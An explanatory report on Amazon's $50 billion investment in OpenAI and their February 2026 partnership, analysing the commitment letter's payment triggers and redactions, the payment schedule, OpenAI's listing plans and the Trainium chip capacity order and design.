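# Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI and the partnership of February 2026

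## What Amazon and OpenAI agreed on 27 February 2026

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI in turn agreed to spend a further $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computing, storage and software to other organisations. The two companies also agreed to build a system for running AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other software. OpenAI made AWS the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier, its platform for organisations to build and manage teams of agents.

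The same set of contracts made Amazon a shareholder in OpenAI, a supplier to it and a seller of its products. At the time, OpenAI's closest partner was still Microsoft, which competes with AWS, and Amazon already owned a stake in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

### Clouds, chips and gigawatts

A cloud provider pays to build data centres and rents out the machines inside them, which spares its customers the cost of building. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told CNBC (2026) on the day of the deal that AWS pays for land, power, chips and networking gear 18 to 24 months before it can earn anything from them. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026. AWS is still very profitable. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, up 39% on a year earlier, and AWS brought in $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion in operating income.

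AI developers need rented machines for training and inference. Training creates a model by running thousands of processors for weeks or months over huge amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, so it grows with the number of users and questions. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week and that its programming interfaces, through which other companies' software calls its models, were handling more than 15 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute. Agents add to the demand for inference because a single task can require a long series of calls to the model.

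Most of this work runs on Nvidia processors. Amazon's alternative is Trainium, a chip for training and inference that customers rent through AWS. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Amazon (2026) said it had received more than 2.1 million AI chips over twelve months, over half of them Trainium.

Companies now describe large computing orders in gigawatts, meaning the electric power that the data centres can draw. A gigawatt is one billion watts. The unit does not count chips or calculations, so a gigawatt of new chips may do far more work than a gigawatt of old ones. In autumn 2025, Constellation Research quoted Amazon as saying it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous twelve months. At that pace, the 2 gigawatts that OpenAI ordered in February 2026 would take about half a year to build.

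AWS sells Amazon Bedrock to companies that want to use AI models but not train them. Customers can use models from several developers under one account, one bill and one set of controls. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reports that Jassy bases his case for Bedrock on the view that no single model will win. He expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two or three years, and most customers to use more than one. He thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, the service through which AWS rents out ordinary computing. Bedrock's main selling point is choice, so it was a problem that in February 2026 it did not offer the main models from OpenAI, the best-known AI brand.

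### OpenAI's earlier dealings with Microsoft and AWS

Microsoft had been OpenAI's sole cloud provider for about two years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025). It later held a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new cloud contract before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in late October 2025, when the two companies revised their terms, but kept others, including exclusivity over the ordinary programming interface to OpenAI's models.

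AWS already offered some OpenAI models before that, though not the ones behind ChatGPT. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and AWS put them on Bedrock. OpenAI (2025) said in November that thousands of Bedrock customers, including Peloton and Thomson Reuters, were using them.

On 3 November 2025, less than a week after Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, OpenAI signed its first big contract with AWS, agreeing to buy $38 billion of computing over seven years. The deal covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 processors, with room to add tens of millions of conventional processors for agents. OpenAI could use the machines both to answer ChatGPT users and to train new models. It was to start using them at once, with all the capacity in place before the end of 2026 and an option to expand after that. According to *OpenAI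 signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025), an Associated Press report in Fortune, the machines were in Amazon's data centres in the United States.

In November 2025, AWS was renting other companies' chips to OpenAI, and Amazon was not buying any shares. Under the February agreement, Amazon would buy shares in OpenAI, and the existing contract would grow from $38 billion to $138 billion and include Amazon's own Trainium chips.

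### The $110 billion funding round

Amazon's $50 billion was the largest part of a funding round that OpenAI announced the same morning. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) put the total at $110 billion, with $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (the company's value before the new investment). Including the investment, the valuation was $840 billion. Tom's Hardware called the round the largest private financing in the history of the technology industry.

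The round then grew by $12 billion. When it closed on 31 March, OpenAI reported $122 billion of committed capital and a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. The valuation before the new money was still $730 billion. The additional $12 billion came from many other investors, including Microsoft, and from individuals who invested more than $3 billion through their banks.

That total counts committed money, some of which was still conditional. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that conditions still applied to $35 billion of Amazon's money, more than a quarter of everything OpenAI said it had raised.

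Nvidia's investment in the round also came with computing capacity. OpenAI said it would use 3 gigawatts of Nvidia capacity for inference and another 2 gigawatts for training, compared with the 2 gigawatts of Trainium. When the round closed in March, OpenAI described Nvidia as the foundation of its infrastructure and said that all its training and most of its inference ran on Nvidia processors. It named Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as its cloud suppliers. By OpenAI's account, it was adding suppliers, as it had been doing for over a year, although some coverage in February treated the Amazon deal as a switch away from Microsoft.

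### The five parts of the announcement

Amazon and OpenAI (2026) each published almost the same text on 27 February. The table lists its five parts and where each stood in December 2026. The latest information on several of them comes from a notice OpenAI (2026) published on 1 December, during AWS's annual conference.

| Part | Promise in February 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Amazon to invest $50 billion: $15 billion at first, $35 billion when certain conditions are met | Amazon had paid all of it by the end of July |
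| Stateful Runtime Environment | The two companies to build it together and offer it on Bedrock within "the next few months" | A jointly built service, Bedrock Managed Agents, is in public preview |
| Frontier distribution | AWS to be the exclusive third-party cloud distributor | Since April OpenAI has been free to sell all its products on any cloud |
| Trainium capacity | OpenAI to consume about 2 gigawatts, as part of the extra $100 billion over eight years | Use begins to ramp up in 2027 |
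| Customised models | OpenAI models that Amazon's teams can adapt for products its customers use | AWS engineers use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on internal tools, which is a different thing |

Developers usually reach a model through a stateless API, a programming interface that treats each request as new, so the developer's software has to send all the necessary context every time. That is tolerable for a chatbot but awkward for an agent that spends three days on a task. The Stateful Runtime Environment was to keep the agent's context, tool state and permissions between steps, and to run alongside the customer's other software on AWS.

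The exclusivity in the Frontier clause applies only to third parties, so OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself. The clause excludes other cloud companies, most obviously Microsoft.

The companies also dated some promises more firmly than others. They gave a rough launch window for the runtime. The chip order covered two generations, Trainium3 and Trainium4, and Amazon expected to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027. The companies gave no date for Frontier on AWS or the customised models. The customised models were the vaguest item. Amazon's developers would be able to use them alongside Nova, Amazon's own family of models, but neither company named a product that would use them.

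### What each side said it wanted

Jassy and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the deal that morning in a joint CNBC interview with Andrew Ross Sorkin. Altman's main reason was a shortage of computing power. He said use of Codex had grown by 30-something percent in the previous week alone, and when OpenAI looked at the growth ahead, "we realized we did not have enough compute to support that." He also wanted to reach Amazon's customers, because AWS could bring OpenAI new demand, and he expected "huge incremental revenue" from it.

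Jassy gave several reasons, the plainest being the return. He said OpenAI would probably be a "very big" winner in the long term and that Amazon would be happy with the investment. Amazon reprinted that passage on its own page about the deal. He also wanted OpenAI to offer its products on Bedrock and to use Trainium. Anthropic was already training its models on the chip, so he could now say that the two largest AI laboratories were both betting on it. That claim is very useful to Amazon as it tries to persuade others to try alternatives to Nvidia.

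The deal also helped Amazon defend its $200 billion of capital spending, which had made investors uneasy. Jassy discussed this only when Sorkin raised it. He said that he and Altman had been talking for some time, that Amazon's projections already included the deal when it announced the figure, and that the deal was a good example of the demand behind the spending. OpenAI's commitment to eight years of purchases makes it easier to defend building data centres that will not open for another two years.

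Jassy based his argument for Trainium on a 30 to 40% advantage in price-performance. If a dollar buys 30 to 40% more computing, the same work costs about 23 to 29% less. A few minutes later, Altman described a larger saving, saying Trainium was 30 to 40% less expensive. Neither man said which Nvidia chip they were comparing it with, or on what kind of work. The claim comes from Amazon, which sells Trainium, and from OpenAI, which had just accepted $50 billion from Amazon. Still, OpenAI did place the order, and it is better able than most buyers to test a chip before buying 2 gigawatts of capacity.

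Sorkin asked both men how long the exclusivity would last, and neither gave a number. Jassy said the partnership would run "for a long time". Altman compared the arrangement for the runtime with the exclusivity Microsoft had over the stateless API, and said he liked aligning with one partner on a piece of technology. His comparison went further than the press release, which applies the word "exclusive" only to Frontier. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had terms that depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work), and Altman said OpenAI was no longer signing deals that stop at that point.

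### The contracts behind the announcement

Most of the documents that bind the two companies are not public. Amazon reported the deal to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 27 February 2026. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes an equity commitment letter, which covers the later $35 billion of shares, and mentions a separate agreement to buy the first $15 billion. It also discloses two commercial contracts in one sentence. One is mainly for AWS to provide cloud services to OpenAI. The other, a joint collaboration agreement, makes certain services that use OpenAI's models available to Amazon and on AWS.

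Amazon attached only the commitment letter and the press release. The letter, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), mentions several other documents. The share purchase agreement between OpenAI and all the investors in the round has the same date as the letter, as does an "Investment Letter" between OpenAI and the Amazon subsidiary that holds the shares. Another document is an AWS Private Pricing Addendum, which, judging by its name, sets what OpenAI pays for cloud services. The oldest is a nondisclosure agreement between the two companies from May 2023.

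The letter also ends Amazon's duty to buy any remaining shares if the joint collaboration agreement validly ends. The public copy gives the number of shares and the final deadline, but Amazon replaced other terms with asterisks. These are the definition of the event that would force it to pay before a stock-market listing and both conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements". The price of the Trainium capacity and the length of the Frontier exclusivity, if the companies wrote them down, are presumably in the contracts that Amazon did not file.

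## How the $50 billion was committed and paid

Amazon committed to buy OpenAI shares in two parts. As it told the SEC in February, it had to pay $15 billion on 31 March 2026, subject to closing conditions. Under the equity commitment letter, it could pay the other $35 billion whenever it chose, but had to pay if OpenAI met certain milestones or listed on the stock market. If neither happened by the end of 2028, Amazon could keep the money. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July 2026, although OpenAI had not listed, and gave no reason for doing so.

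### The share price and the size of the stake

The public documents do not state the price per share, but it can be calculated from the letter, in which Amazon commits $34,999,999,447.98 for 50,895,254 shares, or $687.69 each. The total falls short of $35 billion because the companies agreed that OpenAI would issue only whole shares, and the remaining $552.02 would not buy another. Amazon's initial purchase was to be 21,812,252 shares. At the same price, those cost about $40 less than $15 billion, so the price was evidently the same for both blocks. Together they come to 72,707,506 shares.

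Neither the letter nor the February filing gives OpenAI's total number of shares, so any estimate of Amazon's stake has to be based on OpenAI's valuation. Fifty billion dollars is 5.95% of the February valuation of $840 billion and 5.87% of the $852 billion valuation at which the round closed in March. The March valuation implies a total of about 1.24 billion shares. Press reports have put the stake at about 5%, and Amazon's February documents give no percentage against which to check these estimates.

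Amazon's holding was much smaller for the first few months. By 31 March it had paid for only the first 21.8 million shares, a little under 2% of the company.

Amazon bought Series C Preferred Stock. Preferred shares usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails or is sold, and they can convert into common shares. The exact rights are in a certificate that Amazon did not file. The letter also mentions a companion class, Series C-NV, in which "NV" probably stands for non-voting, so Amazon's Series C shares probably carry votes. Amazon's first-quarter report describes its Anthropic shares as nonvoting preferred stock but does not use the word "nonvoting" for its OpenAI shares (Amazon, 2026).

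Amazon also negotiated protection for shares it had not yet bought. Holders of preferred stock often have anti-dilution rights, which let their shares convert into more common stock if the company later sells shares at a lower price. Under the letter, any such adjustment for Series C holders would also apply to Amazon's unpurchased shares, as if Amazon had owned them all along.

### Three ways to the remaining $35 billion

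Amazon's simplest way to buy some or all of the remaining shares was to send OpenAI written notice, which could be an email, at any time before a listing. The purchase would close on the sixth business day after the notice, although OpenAI could add up to 20 business days for reasonable regulatory reasons.

OpenAI could force the purchase by meeting what Amazon described to the SEC as "specified milestones". This is called a Mandatory Funding Event in the letter. OpenAI had two business days to notify Amazon of one, and Amazon then had five business days to buy all the remaining shares. Amazon could therefore have had to pay $35 billion within about a week and a half of a milestone being met. Amazon redacted the definition of the event, as well as a few words or lines directly after the phrase that obliges it to buy all the remaining shares, which may qualify that obligation.

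A stock-market listing in the United States would also have required Amazon to buy the remaining shares. The listing could be an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, or a direct listing, in which its existing shares start trading. OpenAI would first file a confidential draft of Form S-1, the registration document that the SEC reviews. It would then have to give Amazon at least six weeks' notice of the listing. Amazon would have to complete the purchase four weeks after that notice or five business days after OpenAI made the S-1 public, whichever came later.

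If OpenAI had planned to start trading on 1 October, it would have had to notify Amazon by 20 August. Amazon would have owed the money on 17 September, provided that the S-1 had been public for five business days by then. So Amazon would normally have paid about two weeks before trading began. Amazon's summary for the SEC is less precise and ties the duty to pay to OpenAI "consummating" a listing.

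Until one of these triggers occurred, Amazon in effect held an option to buy OpenAI shares at $687.69 each through 2028, however much their value rose. If OpenAI's value had halved in 2027, and it had neither listed nor met a milestone, Amazon could have let the letter expire and avoided a paper loss of $17.5 billion.

The terms on the whole favoured Amazon. Its main risk was that OpenAI would go public below the February price, which Amazon would still have had to pay. If OpenAI had listed at $500 a share, Amazon would have overpaid by about $9.6 billion, unless the anti-dilution terms compensated it. But OpenAI controlled the timing of its listing and had good reason to avoid a disappointing one.

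### Conditions for closing and the redacted terms

Even after a trigger, Amazon could refuse to pay if certain conditions were not met, most of them standard for a large share purchase. OpenAI had to have kept its promises under the investment contracts, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify this. OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy or any similar process. The statements it had made about itself in the share purchase agreement also had to remain true, but outside a core group of statements, an inaccuracy counted only if it could reasonably amount to a "material adverse effect", the legal term for serious damage to a business.

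Amazon also did not have to buy until it and OpenAI had obtained certain regulatory approvals, which the public copy does not list, or while a law or court order prohibited the purchase. If the law allowed only part of the purchase, Amazon had to buy that part and leave the rest until later. This clause helps explain the payments Amazon eventually made.

Another condition released Amazon from investing once OpenAI had signed an agreement to sell itself. Amazon could waive this condition and buy its shares up to two business days before the sale closed. For example, it could decline to invest if the acquirer was offering $400 a share, but if the offer was $1,000, it could buy at $687.69 and collect the difference within days.

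Amazon could waive any of the conditions that protected it, although a waiver could not make an illegal purchase legal. So Amazon's payment does not prove that OpenAI had met every condition.

Amazon blanked out two conditions under "Commercial Agreements", but the heading shows that its duty to invest depended in some way on the companies' business contracts. The letter also has a blanked-out definition of "Material Breach". That term appears nowhere else in the public text, so it must be used in a hidden passage, most likely the commercial conditions. In that case, Amazon could probably have withheld its money if OpenAI had seriously broken a commercial contract.

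Amazon also hid the meaning of a "Specified Event", but the surrounding clauses contain clues to it. OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days of its senior managers learning of such an event, and again when it ended. Amazon could delay its purchase while the event lasted, and the purchase would go ahead five business days after it ended. If an event began before a listing and was still unresolved a year after the listing, the commitment lapsed. A Specified Event is therefore some kind of trouble that can begin and end, and may last more than a year. A lawsuit or a dispute with Microsoft over what OpenAI could sell on AWS would fit.

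Amazon left all this out on the usual grounds that the information was not material and was of a type it treats as private or confidential. The claim that it was not material is surprising, because the information concerns an event that could oblige Amazon to pay $35 billion within days.

### Amazon's guarantee and the end of the commitment

The buyer named in the letter is Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, a Nevada company that Amazon wholly owns. A holding company may have little money of its own, so the parent, Amazon.com, Inc., guaranteed the whole commitment. If the subsidiary failed to pay, even because it had gone bankrupt, the parent owed the money at once, and OpenAI did not have to pursue the subsidiary first.

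Either side could ask a Delaware court to order the other to complete the purchase, a stronger remedy than damages in a deal like this. The letter capped damages at the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. Claims under the cloud and product contracts did not count towards that cap.

The commitment could end in four ways:

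- Amazon paid in full and received all the shares.
- The joint collaboration agreement between AWS and OpenAI validly ended.
- Twelve months passed after a listing without the end of a Specified Event that had begun before it.
- The calendar reached 31 December 2028.

If the joint collaboration agreement had ended before Amazon had paid all of the $35 billion, OpenAI would have lost its claim to the unpaid part, and Amazon would have lost its right to buy at the February price. The public text does not show what would have counted as a valid termination.

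The commitment ended because Amazon paid. The guarantee has therefore expired, except for any earlier liability, and a collapse of the joint collaboration agreement would no longer affect the share purchase. If Amazon is unhappy with the commercial side of the partnership, it can no longer withhold the $35 billion, and nothing in the public text of the letter allows it to return the shares.

### The payments

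Amazon confirmed in its first-quarter report that it had invested the initial $15 billion before the end of March. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon disclosed the remaining $35 billion in a filing on 31 July. The share numbers given below for the later payments are calculated from the price in the letter.

| Period in 2026 | Amount paid | Shares at $687.69 | Total paid so far |
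|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $15.0 billion | 21.8 million | $15.0 billion |
| April to June | $13.7 billion | about 19.9 million | $28.7 billion |
| July | $21.3 billion | about 31.0 million | $50.0 billion |

Amazon probably paid the $13.7 billion in May or June. Its first-quarter report, from the end of April, covers some events after the quarter closed, including a new $5 billion investment in Anthropic. The report mentions no further purchase of OpenAI shares and still describes the $35 billion as a commitment. Amazon is unlikely to have reported the $5 billion and left out a payment almost three times as large.

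Amazon therefore paid the last of the money about five months after signing the letter and 29 months before the final deadline. That timing fits the press release of 27 February, in which Amazon said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". It is much less clear what those conditions were or whether they were related to the payments.

### What released the money

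Amazon paid in at least two parts, buying about 20 million shares before the end of June and 31 million in July. It seems more likely that Amazon was using its right to purchase "all or any portion" of the shares when it liked than that OpenAI had met a milestone. OpenAI may have met one, but that would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of OpenAI's notice.

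That argument is good but not conclusive, because of the clause on legal limits. US merger law, for example, can require a company to notify the antitrust agencies and wait before it buys a large block of voting shares. If OpenAI met a milestone in June and the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares then, Amazon would have had to buy in parts. The amount, $13.7 billion, is weak evidence for this, because a company free to choose the amount might have picked a rounder number. The text that Amazon blanked out in the milestone clause could also allow for instalments.

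The two payments may also have had different causes. In July Amazon bought everything that was left, as a milestone would have required. It could have bought the first part by choice in May or June and then received a notice from OpenAI in July. PYMNTS mentions that ChatGPT was reportedly close to a billion weekly users that month. Companies might pick such a number as a milestone, but there is no evidence that the letter refers to it.

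The timing also suggests a link between the payments and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. The two companies amended that agreement on 27 April, leaving OpenAI free to sell all its products on any cloud, and both of Amazon's remaining payments very probably came after that. The amendment could have removed an obstacle to payment if one of the hidden commercial conditions required OpenAI to be able to offer its models on AWS, or if a dispute with Microsoft counted as a Specified Event. Such a link would also explain the phrase "in the coming months", since Amazon and OpenAI knew in February that Microsoft still had exclusive rights and might have expected to resolve this soon.

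But the amendment cannot be the whole explanation, because meeting a condition did not in itself oblige Amazon to pay. Under the letter, payment also required a milestone, a listing or a decision by Amazon to buy. The amendment could explain why Amazon felt comfortable investing in May or June when it had not done so in early April, but no public document confirms this explanation.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in February that the conditions for payment could include OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to PYMNTS. The report was right about the listing, which is in the public text of the letter. It may also be right about AGI, since Amazon hid the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event and its filing refers to "milestones" in the plural. But AGI is a poor explanation for the payments. PYMNTS mentions no claim by OpenAI in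 July to have reached AGI, and companies that expected to wait for AGI would have had little reason to promise the money within months. If AGI was a condition, it was probably one of several milestones.

OpenAI's preparations for a listing do not explain the payments either, although the timing suggests a link. OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing on 8 June, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). It could then have sent Amazon the formal notice, but Amazon would not have owed anything until five business days after the S-1 became public. OpenAI put off its listing over the following months, so a public S-1 in July is very unlikely. When The Information reported Amazon's final payment, it noted that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon had not explained its decision.

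The remaining explanation is that Amazon chose to buy the shares early, though its reason is unclear. Its price was fixed, so waiting would not have made the shares more expensive. Keeping the $35 billion for another year would have earned about $1.4 billion at 4% interest, and Amazon could still have walked away if OpenAI ran into trouble before listing or meeting a milestone.

Amazon has not explained why it did so, but there are possible reasons. Once it owned the shares, it could no longer lose its right to them through a Specified Event or the end of the joint collaboration agreement. The purchase also gave OpenAI cash soon after it had promised to spend another $100 billion with AWS. And Amazon could more easily afford the $35 billion because it had about $143 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, according to its first-quarter report.

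Amazon probably chose to make at least the $13.7 billion purchase, perhaps because the April amendment had settled its worries about Microsoft. The July payment is harder to judge. Another voluntary purchase is the simplest explanation, but a milestone would fit the facts nearly as well. The undisclosed definition would settle most of the question.

### Amazon's shares and OpenAI's plans to list

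If OpenAI goes public, Amazon's preferred shares will convert into publicly traded stock. The conversion ratio is in the certificate that Amazon did not file. If the ratio is one for one and there is no stock split, Amazon would own 72.7 million common shares. If a regulatory problem or a Specified Event had delayed the purchase until after the listing, under the letter Amazon would have bought the publicly traded stock at the same effective price. Amazon finished paying before any listing, so it never needed this provision.

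Amazon may not be able to sell its shares straight away. Early shareholders in a company that goes public usually agree not to sell for a period, often 180 days, so that their shares don't all reach the market at once. The public text of the commitment letter contains no such lock-up, but the letter required Amazon to join another agreement among OpenAI's investors, called the "IRA" (probably an investors' rights agreement), and such agreements often include one. The separate Investment Letter between Amazon and OpenAI could also restrict sales. Neither document is public, so outsiders cannot tell how long Amazon would have to hold its shares.

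The date of the listing has slipped since the confidential filing in June. On 19 August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told employees that it "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). Less than a month later OpenAI ruled out a 2026 listing, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked to concern about the pace of AI development. In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

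EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the most specific but least reliable timetable. It reports, without citing a source, that OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If that is right, Amazon made its final payment between five and eleven months before the listing. If Amazon had waited until the listing obliged it to pay, OpenAI would have gone without up to $35 billion for most of that time.

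Amazon's shares in OpenAI have meanwhile gained value on paper. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a new round in November. If OpenAI's share count has not changed much since March, a valuation of $1.25 trillion would make Amazon's $50 billion stake worth about $73 billion. The shares Amazon bought with the final $21.3 billion, only a few months earlier and at the February price, would be worth about $31 billion.

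That valuation is uncertain. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the round was still open and that OpenAI was seeking at most $20 billion. In September the company had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it expected. The $11 billion may be the part it had raised by early November.

OpenAI's business also looked weaker by the end of the year. In *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) described a memo in which Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of success, while other reports said that sales growth had stalled. Amazon still has a wide margin. If its OpenAI shares convert one for one and OpenAI does not split its stock, Amazon will make a profit at any share price above $687.69. Based on the share count implied by the March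 valuation, OpenAI's value would have to fall by almost a third from $1.25 trillion before Amazon lost money.

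## OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips

OpenAI committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity as part of the $100 billion, eight-year expansion of its $38 billion contract with AWS. The commitment covers Trainium3, which AWS was already renting out, and Trainium4, which was still in development. Amazon and OpenAI said the capacity would support the Stateful Runtime Environment, Frontier and "other advanced workloads". Most of that work is inference, although "other advanced workloads" could include training.

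ABI Research's *Amazon Invests in and Partners with OpenAI* notes that OpenAI will keep using the Nvidia machines in the November 2025 contract in addition to the Trainium chips.

The companies did not say when OpenAI must reach 2 gigawatts or how the order divides between Trainium3 and Trainium4. The split affects how much computing OpenAI gets, because the order is measured in electric power and AWS expects Trainium4 to be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If so, one gigawatt of each would do roughly the work of 3 gigawatts of Trainium3, and 2 gigawatts of Trainium4 would do roughly the work of 4. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to prefer Trainium4, but it would have to wait for it.

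### How a Trainium chip works

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large grids. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one grid after another, which is the operation Trainium chips are mainly designed to perform.

*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the design of the Trainium3 chip, which has eight cores (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). Each core has a "tensor engine" that multiplies grids of numbers using a systolic array, a block of small arithmetic units through which numbers move in step. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the result to a running total, and passes the numbers to the next unit. The chip can therefore use a number many times after fetching it once, which saves time and power. For 8-bit numbers the array measures 512 by 128, so each core can carry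 out 65,536 multiplications at every step.

Three smaller engines perform the remaining calculations. The vector engine handles those in which each output depends on many inputs, such as turning a list of scores into probabilities. The scalar engine processes numbers one by one, and the last engine can run any C++ program, for operations the designers did not foresee. All four engines can work at the same time.

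Trainium has a few large cores, while Nvidia's processors have many small ones. Large cores have less control overhead, which usually suits generative AI. Trainium also has separate cores for exchanging data with other chips. On Nvidia's processors, the same cores handle both computation and data exchange, and engineers have to tune the balance between them.

Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. For example, Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model that AWS released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1,100 gigabytes. A Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least eight chips.

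To produce one token, the chips have to read 55 gigabytes of weights. A single chip can read 4.9 terabytes a second, enough for at most 89 tokens a second. Eight chips sharing the work could produce about 700, not counting delays in passing data between them. One reading of the weights can serve many users at once, so grouping users together can make each token cheaper for the operator, but each user then usually waits longer.

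### How AWS joins the chips together

AWS sells Trainium3 in groups called UltraServers, whose chips are linked closely enough to run one large model together. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two sizes, one with 64 chips in four servers and the other with 144 chips in 36 servers. Both fill two racks. According to Patel and colleagues, the smaller version is air-cooled and the larger is liquid-cooled. They expected most of the Trainium3 chips that AWS deployed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version.

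In the previous generation, each chip had direct links only to its neighbours. Trainium3 adds switches that connect all the chips in an UltraServer. This helps with mixture-of-experts models, such as Ergo, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model. Those parts may be on different chips, so any chip may need to send data to any other.

AWS calls the new network "all-to-all", but it started with switches that had too few ports for that. Patel and colleagues found that data might need up to four hops between chips in the larger UltraServer, and that the links between its two racks have less than a tenth of the capacity of the links within a rack. AWS planned to replace the switches with better ones during the chip's life. Until then, engineers can avoid most of the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic inside one rack.

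A slower network joins UltraServers into clusters. It gives each chip 200 gigabits a second, less than a fiftieth of the chip's bandwidth within an UltraServer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* puts the maximum cluster size at hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI would need a cluster of that size mainly for training, since for inference it can run many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips.

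### Published figures for Trainium3 and Trainium4

AWS put Trainium3 on general sale on 2 December 2025 and published the main figures in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Most of the figures it has published for Trainium4 are multiples of Trainium3's, which the table converts into approximate amounts. A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second, and FP4, FP8, BF16 and FP32 are ways of storing a number in 4, 8, 16 or 32 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory and usually time, but makes the numbers less precise.

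| Per chip | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 2.52 petaflops | about 25 petaflops (10 times) |
| FP8 speed | 2.52 petaflops | no figure |
| BF16 speed | 0.67 petaflops | no figure |
| FP32 speed | 0.18 petaflops | no figure |
| Memory | 144 GB | about 288 GB (twice) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB a second | about 25 TB a second (5 times) |
| Most chips in one linked group | 144 | 1,152 |
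| Power efficiency | no figure | twice that of Trainium3 |
| Availability | since December 2025 | second half of 2027 |

*AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman gave most of the Trainium4 figures at the company's re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. The size of the linked groups comes from *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A year earlier, AWS had aimed for six times the calculation speed and four times the memory bandwidth. AWS attributes part of the improvement to AI agents, which ran hundreds of parallel experiments on the chip's power use. In under a week, the agents made one important training circuit 30% more efficient, work that used to take months.

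Trainium4's tenfold speed-up in FP4, a 4-bit number format, is so large partly because Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, whereas rival chips gain speed from the smaller format. The fivefold rise in memory bandwidth is probably a better guide to how much faster Trainium4 will produce text.

The efficiency figure is also hard to interpret. A chip that does ten times the work but is only twice as efficient must draw five times the power. Trainium4 may well need much more power than Trainium3, but Garman could also have been comparing efficiency on a different kind of work.

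### Trainium3SR

AWS announced another chip, Trainium3SR, at the same conference, nine months after the deal with OpenAI. The deal mentions only Trainium3 and Trainium4, so it is unclear whether OpenAI can count Trainium3SR towards the 2 gigawatts. The chip would suit the agents that the capacity is meant to support.

A model generates an answer in two stages. During "prefill", it reads the whole prompt and builds a working memory of it. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so arithmetic is the main limit. During "decode", the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights and the working memory again for each token. Memory bandwidth then becomes the limit, and much of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

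AWS splits these stages between two chips, with Trainium3 doing the prefill and a new chip doing the decode (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). The new chip holds its data in SRAM, memory that sits on the processor, so the data has almost no distance to travel. SRAM takes up much more space per byte than ordinary memory, so most AI chips contain little of it.

Ergo produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with Trainium3SR. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code for a task takes an agent 50 seconds at the lower speed and about 9 at the higher one. Over dozens of such tasks, the difference could be half an hour.

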